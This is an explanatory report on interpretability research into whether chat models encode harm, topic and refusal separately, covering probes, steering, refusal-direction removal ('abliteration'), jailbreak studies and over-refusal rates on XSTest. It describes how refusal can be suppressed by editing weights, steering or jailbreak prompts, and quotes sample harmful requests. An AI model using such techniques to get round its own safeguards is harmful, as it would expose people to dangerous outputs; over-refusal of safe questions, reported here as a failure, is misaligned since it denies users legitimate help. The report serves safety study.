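# Do language models recognise a topic and recognise harm by separate internal computations?

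## What the question means and how it can be tested

Public chat models go through safety training, which teaches them to decline some requests and help with the rest. They will normally explain how a firewall works but decline to write a program that steals passwords. Researchers know much more about this training than about how it changes the network. A model could give the same refusal to the password request because it recognised that complying would hurt somebody, or because it recognised only that the request is about breaking into computers, a subject on which its training examples mostly ended in a refusal.

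Four requests pull them apart:

- How does a firewall decide which traffic to block?
- Write a program that copies the saved passwords off my colleague's laptop.
- How long should I simmer lentil soup?
- What can I stir into my flatmate's soup so that she falls ill and suspects nothing?

The firewall question and the password request are both about computer security, and the lentil question and the poisoning request are both about cooking. In each pair, only the second is harmful. A model that sorted requests by topic alone would refuse the firewall question and help with the poisoning.

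Topic recognition is a model's internal representation of what a text is about. Harm recognition is its internal representation that a request is harmful, whatever the topic. Refusal is the behaviour of declining a request. A model that declines the firewall question over-refuses, perhaps because the topic alone triggered the refusal. A model that answers the poisoning request may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. Those two failures need different fixes. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that nobody can distinguish them using only the model's output, which is the main reason to examine its internal computations. A model might have a general representation of harm that applies to any topic, a separate one for each kind of wrongdoing, or only representations of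 alarming words and subjects.

### Reading a model's internal state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest open models in this research, has 24 layers, and each vector holds 896 numbers.

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It reads the running vector at each position and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the methods for studying model internals, write the step at layer ℓ as

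h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention part has added its share. Attention mostly carries information from one token position to another, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms what it finds at each position. Since every component only adds, the stream at any layer is the sum of the original token's vector and everything that earlier components have written. Information can therefore sit in the stream long after anything has a use for it.

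The position at which activations are read also matters. The activation at the word "laptop" reflects only that word and the text before it. At the last position before the reply, the model has processed the whole request and is about to produce the first word of its answer, so this is a natural place to look for anything related to refusal.

Much of the research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of activations. If φ is the direction for "this is about cooking", then the dot product φ·h, the projection of the activation h onto φ, measures how strongly cooking is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation, with known exceptions for concepts that have a more complicated shape.

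A linear probe is the simplest tool built on that assumption. A researcher collects activations h from prompts with known labels and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w·h + b is high for, say, harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. If the probe then labels new prompts correctly, the activations contain information about the label that a weighted sum can extract.

The difference in means is simpler still, because there is nothing to fit. Average the activations over the harmful prompts, average them over the harmless prompts, and subtract:

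r = mean of h(x) over harmful x − mean of h(x) over harmless x

The result r is a direction from the typical harmless activation towards the typical harmful one. A new prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto r. Finding r takes little data. In twelve models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, Llorente-Saguer found that such directions stopped improving at about 50 examples of each kind.

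Unlike both of these methods, sparse autoencoders don't require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. Models appear to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts each activation h into a much longer list z, made up almost entirely of zeros. It then reconstructs h as h ≈ Dz, where each column of D is a direction. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises lists with many non-zero entries. Each entry of z is called an SAE feature, and researchers name it by inspecting the texts on which it is most active. One weakness of the method is feature absorption, which Barez and colleagues describe as a general feature failing to activate because a more specific one has taken over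 its direction. An autoencoder with a feature for "malicious hacking" could therefore hide a general harm signal in the model.

All of these read the activations. Steering changes them. While the model runs, the researcher adds a chosen direction v to the residual stream,

h̃ = h + αv

with α setting the strength, and observes what the model then writes. If the behaviour shifts reliably, the direction has a causal influence on it.

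Reading and changing activations requires access to a model's weights, which outside researchers have only for open models. Most results in this field therefore come from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Where the labels come from

A direction fitted to prompts represents whatever distinguishes those prompts, so interpreting it requires knowing how they were made. Papers throughout this literature reuse the same few prompt sets.

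AdvBench is the usual source of harmful prompts. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it to test attacks on safety training, and describe it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* as 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Their criterion was that most safety-trained models try to avoid such outputs and will not produce them when asked directly. They did not argue about what ought to be off limits. An AdvBench label of "harmful" therefore nearly means "models refuse this", which makes it harder to use the dataset to distinguish harm recognition from refusal.

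*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is broader. It contains 510 behaviours in seven subject categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and copyright violation. A hundred of them ask for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues used GPT-4 to summarise the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote by hand behaviours that they judged to break laws or widely held norms. "Harmful" here means roughly what AI companies prohibited in early 2024, and there is no particular reason to expect a model to use a single internal signal for both song lyrics and nerve agents.

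The harmless examples usually come from *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which was designed to provide cheap training data for a small instruction-following model, not to serve as a control group. *Alpaca* started with 175 instructions written by people and used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 more in the same style. The result is a bland collection of everyday tasks.

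*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the set with the most carefully chosen contrasts. It has 250 safe questions that sound alarming, in ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence inside video games and definitions of crimes. Röttger and colleagues then made small edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, so that a question about killing a Python process (a running program) sits beside one about killing a person. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

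The XSTest pairs control for wording but mostly not for topic. Replacing "a Python process" with "a person" keeps the verb "kill" but changes the topic from computing to murder. A direction fitted to such pairs can't depend on the word "kill", but it can still depend on the topic. Controlling for topic requires a harmful and a harmless prompt on the same topic, ideally with nearly identical phrasing. The rest of this report calls these a matched pair.

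### How the question arose

The modern form of the question comes from a result about refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied thirteen open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions, drawn from AdvBench and two similar sets, and over 128 instructions from Alpaca, using the positions between the end of the request and the start of the reply. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. Raising the strength of this direction makes the models refuse even harmless requests, and lowering it makes them comply with harmful ones.

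The "refusal direction" offers a surprisingly simple way to control a behaviour that takes rounds of training to instil. It is much less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues use the name to describe what the direction does, and they acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

The sample prompts from Arditi and colleagues show why the question remains open. The harmful ones ask how to break into a secured location, run a phishing scam and write a computer virus. The harmless ones ask for the syntax of a sentence, a Memorial Day speech and the number of hours a person should sleep. The two sets differ in harm, but also almost entirely in topic. They also differ in how the model responds, because Arditi and colleagues removed from their validation and test data any harmful request that the model did not seem likely to refuse and any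 harmless request that it did seem likely to refuse. This filter makes sense for studying refusal, but it means that topic, harm and refusal all change together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The contrast is still common. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) builds its refusal direction by contrasting 450 AdvBench prompts with 450 from Alpaca. Such a contrast can pick up features even cruder than topic. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench instruction ends in a full stop and that Alpaca instructions almost never do. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Llorente-Saguer removes this shortcut by stripping the punctuation, but topic can't be stripped out in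 the same way, which is why the choice of comparison prompts matters so much.

### A worked example

A toy example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The first represents topic, from 0 for cooking to 4 for hacking, and the second represents harm, from 0 to 1. Topic has the larger range because it presumably affects far more of what a model writes than harmfulness does. A benign cooking request is then at (0, 0), a benign hacking request at (4, 0) and a harmful hacking request at (4, 1).

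Now build a "harm direction" in the customary way, with harmful hacking on one side and benign cooking on the other. The difference in means is

(4, 1) − (0, 0) = (4, 1)

The true harm axis is (0, 1). The cosine between this axis and the supposed harm direction is 1/√17, or about 0.24, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The angle between them is about 76 degrees, so the supposed harm direction points almost entirely along the topic axis.

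Its accuracy on the training data doesn't reveal this. When prompts are projected onto the direction, scaled to length 1, harmful hacking scores 17/√17 = 4.12 and benign cooking scores 0. A threshold halfway between them, at 2.06, classifies every training prompt correctly. The problem appears on the two kinds of request missing from the training data.

| Request | Position (topic, harm) | Score on the unmatched direction | Verdict at 2.06 | Score on the matched direction |
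|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign cooking | (0, 0) | 0 | harmless | 0 |
| Harmful hacking | (4, 1) | 4.12 | harmful | 1 |
| Benign hacking | (4, 0) | 3.88 | harmful (wrong) | 0 |
| Harmful cooking | (0, 1) | 0.24 | harmless (wrong) | 1 |

Benign hacking scores 3.88, just below malicious hacking, and the detector flags it. The harmful cooking request scores 0.24 and passes. A model that sorted requests by topic would produce the same errors, but this model's activations do record harm, on the second coordinate. The errors come from the comparison used to build the detector. A matched pair fixes them because its difference, (4, 1) − (4, 0) = (0, 1), is the harm axis. A threshold of 0.5 on that axis classifies all four requests correctly.

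Real sets of harmful prompts cover many topics, which partly reduces the influence of topic. Suppose that the harmful prompts are spread evenly over n topics, each with its own axis and each lying 4 units from the everyday prompts. The topic offsets then partly average out, and the cosine with the harm axis rises to 1/√(1 + 16/n). It reaches 0.55 with seven topics, the number of categories in HarmBench, and 0.71 with sixteen. Averaging cannot remove anything that the harmful topics share with one another but not with everyday prompts, such as a general association with crime or alarming vocabulary. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that directions of this kind could in principle reflect the topic of the prompts. How large the topic component is in real models has to be measured.

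The toy model also shows why steering does not settle the question. Adding the unmatched direction (4, 1) to the lentil question's activation, at (0, 0), moves it to where a harmful hacking request would be. If the model now refuses, it may be reacting to the 1 or to the 4. A direction can therefore affect refusal even when it mixes topic and harm.

### Why decoding does not show use

Even if a probe predicts harm from the activations with high accuracy on properly matched prompts, the model might not use the information the probe detects.

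Barez and colleagues argue that even a linear probe's success does not show that the network uses the feature the probe detects. This contradicts a common belief, recorded by Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*, that linear probes reveal features the network uses, whereas more complex probes risk inferring features it does not. A probe can succeed by detecting something correlated with the property, as the full stop is with harm in AdvBench. It can also detect information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads, which is possible because the residual stream is additive. A sufficiently flexible probe can also find patterns in noise.

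Researchers can address some of these worries by training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its success on the real ones mostly reflects its own flexibility rather than what the model represents. The comparison can't detect when the model represents a property but doesn't use it.

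To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene on the activations. The researcher can erase the information from them and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The researcher can also run the model on the password request, copy the component of the activation that the harm probe reads, and insert it while the model processes the firewall question. If the model then treats the firewall question as harmful, the component carries information that the model acts on.

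In both experiments, a change in behaviour is good evidence of influence, though Barez and colleagues stress that the direction may be only one of several representations of the concept. Unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence against influence, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer another way. So a successful harm probe, on its own, shows only that the model contains information it could use to judge harm.

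### Four senses of "separable"

Researchers who report that a model separates topic from harm, or harm from refusal, can be making claims of very different strength. This section presents those claims from weakest to strongest.

1. Both can be decoded. One probe recovers the topic and another recovers the harm, each while the other property varies.
2. They lie along different directions. The direction that best tracks harm differs from the direction that best tracks topic.
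3. One can be changed without the other. Some intervention alters the model's harm recognition and leaves its topic recognition as it was, or the reverse.
4. They depend on different weights. The parts of the network that compute harm are not the parts that compute topic.

Most problems with decoding arise from the condition that the other property must vary. In the toy model, the unmatched direction separates its own training data perfectly but would fail a test with the topic held fixed. A harm probe meets the first standard only if it can distinguish the password request from the firewall question.

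A wide angle between two directions is weak evidence that a model computes two things separately, because almost any two directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in the 896 dimensions of Qwen2.5-0.5B typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in size, which puts them within a couple of degrees of a right angle. The angle can also be wide when a researcher meant to measure the same thing twice. In four instruction-tuned models of about a billion parameters or less, Llorente-Saguer contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, fitting one direction to activations pooled over the words of the prompt and another to the activation at the last position before the reply. The two directions lay about 73 degrees apart, but each still separated harmful from harmless prompts when applied to the other's activations, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Perhaps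 one direction tracks harm and the other tracks the coming refusal, as researchers who regard harm and refusal as separate signals would expect. Llorente-Saguer leaves that undecided and concludes that the direction a probe finds is specific to how the activations are read and need not be the feature that the model computes with.

Independent change is a stronger standard because it concerns what the model does. If a researcher can steer a model into treating the lentil question as dangerous while it still gives correct cooking times, then something in the model represents harm and not cooking. The same weights may still produce both signals, since a single layer can write to two perpendicular directions at once. Only the fourth sense, different weights, concerns whether the computations themselves are separate, and it matters most to anyone worried that training away one ability will damage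 the other.

The usual test for the two stronger senses is the double dissociation, a method from neuropsychology, where researchers infer how the brain is organised from the effects of damage. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains that if one lesion impairs the first function and spares the second, and another lesion impairs the second and spares the first, researchers infer that the two functions are relatively independent. In the textbook example, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

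The test needs a second deletion because the result of the first could have two explanations. Suppose that deleting a set of weights leaves the model unable to tell the password request from the firewall question, while its score on a computer-security exam holds steady. Harm recognition and topic knowledge might be separate, or judging harm might simply be the more fragile ability, the first to fail after any kind of damage. A different deletion that ruins the exam score but spares the harm judgement rules out the second explanation, because if harm judgement were always the more fragile ability, it would have failed too.

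Neuropsychologists dispute how far double dissociations are evidence of separate components. The traditional reading assumes that the mind consists of modules, and *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes that critics have attacked that assumption at length. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites older work in which double dissociations appeared in distributed systems, including connectionist networks, that had no separable components in the strong sense. In research on short-term memory, psychologists had taken double dissociations between verbal and spatial tasks as a sign of two separate stores. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduced such a pattern in a simulation with no dedicated verbal or spatial store. The simulated tasks differed mainly in the features they encoded, and this difference was enough to produce the dissociation.

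This objection is especially strong for language models because they are connectionist networks. If cutting one set of weights removes harm recognition and spares topic knowledge, and cutting another does the reverse, the two abilities do not rest on exactly the same weights. That finding is substantial and is the one that matters for many practical purposes, but it does not establish that the model contains a self-contained unit for judging harm. To support that claim, a researcher would also have to trace which components compute the harm signal and show that the same components compute it when the topic changes from hacking to soup.

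## The view that models hold a judgement of harm of its own

The most hopeful view is that a chat model judges whether a request is harmful, on everyday topics such as soup as well as sensitive ones such as passwords, and then refuses harmful requests in a separate step. If this is right, the harm signal should sometimes be correct when the model's behaviour is wrong, and it should remain when researchers remove the model's tendency to refuse. Strengthening the signal should also change the model's answers to questions about harm, which merely pushing the model towards refusing would not do. Experiments have supported each prediction to some degree, mostly in small open models.

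### Reading a prompt in two places

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest case for this view in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. A chat program puts the user's words in a template that ends with markers showing that the user's turn is over. Zhao and colleagues first found that when they deleted these markers, the models refused harmful instructions much less often. The instructions themselves were unchanged, so in some cases the refusal must form at the markers.

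This suggested comparing the last token of the user's instruction, which in the password request is the full stop after "laptop", with the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing markers. Attention can reach the entire instruction from both positions, so the model could hold a judgement about it at either one.

To find out what each position holds, Zhao and colleagues sorted plain instructions, with no jailbreak tricks in them, into four groups. Two are the groups that safety training aims for: harmful instructions that the model refuses and harmless ones that it accepts. In these, harm and refusal always go together. The other two groups consist of mistakes, namely harmful instructions that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. For each mistake, Zhao and colleagues asked which of the two well-behaved groups its activation h resembled more. Writing μ for the centre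 of a group, the score is

s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

If a position holds information about harm, the accepted harmful instructions should score high and the refused harmless ones should score low. If it holds information about refusal, the pattern should reverse.

Zhao and colleagues found the first pattern at the end of the instruction and the second at the end of the prompt. When a model wrongly declined a harmless instruction, its activation at the end of the instruction tended to resemble those of other harmless instructions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports scores for every template token after the instruction and for the three tokens before its end. Only the activations at the instruction's last token separated both kinds of mistake by harm in all three models.

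Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the clustering. The end of the prompt may also hold a judgement of harm that is sometimes wrong. A model that mistook a harmful instruction for a harmless one would accept it, and the activation would sit among those of accepted harmless instructions. Clustering can't rule this out, because it compares activations with labels that people assigned.

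The choice of position can also introduce a confound, because the activation at the instruction's last token depends partly on which token that is. If the harmful instructions end in full stops and the harmless ones don't, as was true of the prompts before Llorente-Saguer cleaned them up, a direction computed as the difference in means at this position could partly reflect the presence of full stops. But that would not easily explain what happens when Zhao and colleagues steer with the direction.

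### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues compute both directions as differences in mean activations. The harm direction is the mean for harmful instructions minus the mean for harmless ones, taken at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction is the mean for refused instructions minus the mean for accepted ones, taken at the end of the whole prompt. In Llama 2, they report a cosine of around 0.1 between the two directions, an angle of about 84 degrees.

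Adding either direction to a harmless instruction makes the models refuse it. This could happen because a judgement of harm leads to refusal, or because both directions are versions of the same refusal signal. To distinguish these explanations, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether the instruction could cause harm. For instance, the prompt states that a user wants to make a cake, and continues: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'."

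The trick is in the two permitted answers. "Certainly" is a typical opening for a reply that complies, and "No" has the sense of a refusal. A push towards refusing should therefore produce "No", while a push towards seeing the instruction as harmful should produce "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

| What the user wants | Answer without steering | With the harm direction | With the refusal direction |
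|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The most important entry is the "Certainly" for the cake, because adding the harm direction would have favoured "No" if it were the same as the refusal direction. The harm direction also can't simply promote agreeable words, because adding it to an ordinary harmless instruction makes the model refuse. Both effects would be explained if the direction contributes to the model's judgement of harm.

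A reader of the authors' online summary objected to the label "refusal rate" in the chart for this test. The authors confirmed that the chart showed how often the model answered "No". The reader argued that a real refusal would be to decline the question, so a steered model that answers "No" has not refused, and that this perhaps undermines the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal. The authors replied that the test deliberately forces a choice between two words. They said the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, which is to make the model produce words with a refusing sense, and that the context determines which words. They accepted that this may be shallower than what the reader meant by a true refusal. Without the forced choice, they expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No".

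The objection doesn't cast doubt on the harm direction's effect, but it weakens the claim about the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues conclude that steering along the refusal direction mostly leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. The cake example can't show this, because the model already answered "No" before steering and would still answer "No" whether the direction left its judgement alone or forced out that word. The bomb example is more informative. Steering along the refusal direction changes the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which as a judgement would mean that making a bomb is harmless. A direction that represented harm would not do that. So the refusal direction does seem to be something other than a harm signal, but it is harder to tell whether the model's judgement stays the same under steering.

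### When the model complies anyway

Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, can test whether harm recognition and refusal are separate without steering the model. If they are separate, some jailbreaks should block the refusal but leave the recognition in place. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal score overall, but the harm score stayed high for some types of jailbreak. They got a similar result when they retrained models to accept harmful instructions, which reversed the models' behaviour but had little effect on the harm signal. This encouraged them to build Latent Guard, a detector based on that signal.

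Some jailbreaks work differently. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B under three kinds of attack. DAN, which asks the model to play a character, suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact, as the view predicts. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both, so its prompts looked much like benign ones. PAIR, which rewords the request until it works, pushed the harm signal below zero and activated the refusal signal, yet the model complied. The PAIR result is hard to explain with any simple account, including the one in which the model refuses whenever the refusal direction is active.

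Chua and colleagues then averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each response and fitted new directions to them. The harm signal returned strongly under DAN and PAIR, and more weakly under CodeAttack. They conclude that a model can recognise harmful content while writing it, even if it failed to recognise the request as harmful. That may be right, but the new harm direction contrasts harmful replies with benign replies to other prompts, and a signal for subjects such as weapons or fraud would also become active once the model began writing about them.

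Their measurements also show that the separation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular only in the late layers. A cosine like the 0.1 for Llama 2 therefore applies only to the part of the network where it was measured. Chua and colleagues found the same two directions in all five model families they tested and extended the analysis to models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, so the separation is unlikely to be limited to a few small models.

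### A signal that outlasts refusal

Llorente-Saguer tested more models, without steering them, and asked whether the signal depends on refusal at all. The twelve models comprise three versions from each of four families. The base version has had its initial training on text but no training as a chat assistant. The instruction-tuned version is the ordinary chat model. The third, "abliterated" version is a copy of the chat model with its weights edited to remove the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified.

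For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, chose the layer using 50 more of each, and tested the result on other prompts, including three prompt sets that played no part in the fitting. The fitting starts from the difference in means and adjusts the direction w to increase

U(w) = average of σ(w·x⁺ − w·x⁻)

over all pairs of a harmful activation x⁺ and a harmless one x⁻. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so U is a smooth stand-in for AUROC. The mean AUROC over the twelve models was 0.982.

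| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Qwen3.5 (0.8B) | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Gemma-3 (1B) | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.980 |

The last two columns are the clearest evidence here that a harm signal can exist without refusal. These edited models have lost the direction that produces refusals, but a simple weighted sum still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer reports a difference of at most 0.003 between the two columns. That fits the averages over the four families, although the difference within Qwen2.5 is 0.007, which is still tiny.

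The AUROCs are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because a random direction, with its sign chosen to fit the test data, scored between 0.54 and 0.74 depending on the model. The prompt sets evidently differ in so many ways that even a random direction partly separates them.

Zhao and colleagues experimented only on chat models. Base models add evidence because they haven't been trained to refuse, so their signal can't be a by-product of that training. In three of the four families, the direction fitted to the base model also works on the chat model, with a loss of at most 0.010 in AUROC. In the fourth, Gemma-3, further training rotates the direction by 73 degrees, and the base model's direction has an AUROC of only 0.922 on the chat model. A direction fitted afresh to the chat model still does well, so the training seems to have changed the signal's direction without destroying the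 signal.

There are also signs that the early signal can influence behaviour. The exploratory report *harmfulness directions in olmo* describes steering a finished chat model with harm directions taken from earlier stages of its training. Directions from late in pretraining had modest effects of the expected kind, while those from any stage after pretraining were much more effective. This is consistent with the idea that pretraining supplies most of the representation and later training connects it to the model's replies, but doesn't establish it.

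However, the signal in base models could also reflect topic. A model that has learnt to predict text from all over the internet must represent what a text is about, and AdvBench and Alpaca cover very different topics. In three of the families, the difference in means already achieves an AUROC above 0.92 in early layers. Alarming vocabulary would be available that early, but a judgement about what somebody intends to do with an answer would probably need more processing.

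### Why the two directions differ by 73 degrees

Llorente-Saguer's two directions, about 73 degrees apart, differ only in how he read the activations. For one he took the maximum over the words of the prompt, and for the other he used the last position before the reply. Arditi and colleagues also used that last position for the refusal direction, so the angle might seem to further support Zhao and colleagues.

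Llorente-Saguer tested how the two are related by deleting directions from the activations. Deleting a direction w of length 1 means replacing each activation x with

x′ = x − (x·w)w

which sets its component along w to zero and changes nothing else. Llorente-Saguer first deleted the difference in means from the maximum-over-words activations of the four chat models and then fitted a new direction to what was left. The mean AUROC fell to 0.598, and the two Qwen models were close to guessing. With this way of reading, then, most of the signal lies along a single direction. Deleting the last-position direction from the same kind of activations changed the AUROC by 0.020 at most. One can remove almost everything that separates the prompts in one reading and leave the other nearly untouched.

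This apparent evidence for two separate features may be a product of the method used to read the activations. Taking the maximum keeps the highest value that each number in the activation reaches at any word in the prompt, so one number may come from "passwords" and the next from "colleague". The model generally doesn't compute the resulting vector at any position, so no layer reads from it. A direction fitted to such vectors is useful for classifying prompts, but it may not correspond to anything the model uses. The directions are also somewhat related. The 73-degree angle between them corresponds to a cosine of 0.29, about ten times what random directions would typically give in a space of this size.

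This is why Llorente-Saguer calls such directions protocol-specific and doesn't treat either as the feature the model computes with. Finding that feature would take steering or sparse autoencoders. The same caution applies to Zhao and colleagues' two directions, which also come from different positions. The angle between them would be weak evidence without the inversion test, in which the two directions push the answer about the cake towards opposite words.

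### The harmless prompts

These experiments are good evidence that harm recognition, or something closely correlated with it, is different from refusal. Models can have a signal for harm without ever having learnt to refuse, keep it after losing the ability to refuse, and comply with a request while it is strong. In at least some models, changing the signal alters answers about harm in a way that steering them towards refusal would not.

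Whether the signal reflects harm or topic depends on the harmless examples used for comparison. According to Chua and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues derived their harm direction from the same harmful and harmless data that Arditi and colleagues used, but read it at a different token. If so, the harmless examples were everyday instructions from Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer also fitted every direction against Alpaca, and used the harder questions of XSTest only for evaluation. Chua and colleagues compared 300 AdvBench prompts with 300 from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. In all three comparisons, the topic varies along with the harm.

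*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses a more careful method, building its harm direction from harmful requests paired with closely matched harmless ones. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, this direction separated the two kinds of request by about five standard deviations and had a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction. The harm and refusal directions therefore differ even when the prompts are well matched. It is still unclear how much of the signal in the other studies comes from topic.

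Most of their findings would look the same if the signal broadly represented crime, weapons and similar subjects. Such a representation would exist in base models and survive the removal of refusal. Harmful instructions that a model accepts would cluster with those it refuses, because they are about the same things. The harmless instructions that Zhao and colleagues' models wrongly refused are harder to explain this way. The models presumably refused these instructions because they resembled harmful ones, yet their representations at the end of the instruction clustered with the harmless group. But many over-refused questions resemble harmful ones only in their wording. A question about killing a Python process is about computing, so a model that grouped prompts by topic would also put it with the harmless ones.

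The inversion test has the same weakness. Adding a direction fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca may move the representation of the cake prompt towards harm, or only towards the topics that AdvBench covers, and a model that relied on topic alone could answer "Certainly" in either case. A useful control would steer with a direction built entirely from harmless prompts, such as questions about the history of explosives minus questions about baking. If that also changed the answer to the cake prompt to "Certainly", topic alone could explain the result. If it didn't, and a direction built from matched pairs did, the case for a judgement of harm distinct from topic would be much stronger.

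## The view that apparent harm recognition is mostly wording and topic

Most of these results have a simpler explanation. A probe could separate harmful prompts from everyday ones almost perfectly by tracking their vocabulary, subject or sentence structure, without tracking harm. This can be taken to show either that probes measure harm recognition poorly or that models represent little beyond the associations the probes pick up. There is good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second.

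### Familiar prompts and unseen ones

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on seven open chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Its input was the activation at the prompt's last token in the model's last layer. When the test prompts came from the same sets as the training prompts, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

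Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on datasets that were not used in training. The harmless training prompts still came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test sets were HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful prompts, and Dolly, which contains harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of each set that the probes flagged as harmful. A good probe would flag nearly all of HarmBench and AdvBench and almost none of Dolly.

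| Model | BeaverTailsEval: Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench | ForbiddenQuestions: Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 15.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
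| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.4 | 21.0 | 36.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

No probe caught half of either harmful set, and larger models gave no reliable advantage. In nine of the fourteen rows of results (seven models, two training sets), the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. Moving the threshold would be unlikely to produce a good detector in those cases, though it could if harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones.

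The pattern makes more sense if the probes learned to tell questions from commands. ForbiddenQuestions and most of BeaverTailsEval consist of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of commands. A probe that flagged every question as harmful would do very well on this training data. It would miss most of AdvBench and HarmBench, whose harmful prompts are mostly commands, and flag part of Dolly, which contains many harmless questions. Wang and colleagues don't test this exact explanation, though their later experiments point towards something similar.

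### What word counts can do

If a probe's accuracy reflects an understanding of harm, the probe should clearly outperform a method that doesn't use a language model. Wang and colleagues compared their probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which count how often each word, or each run of two or three words, occurs in the harmful and the harmless training prompts and use those frequencies to classify new prompts. On familiar data, the classifiers using single words and pairs of words reached accuracies between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95.

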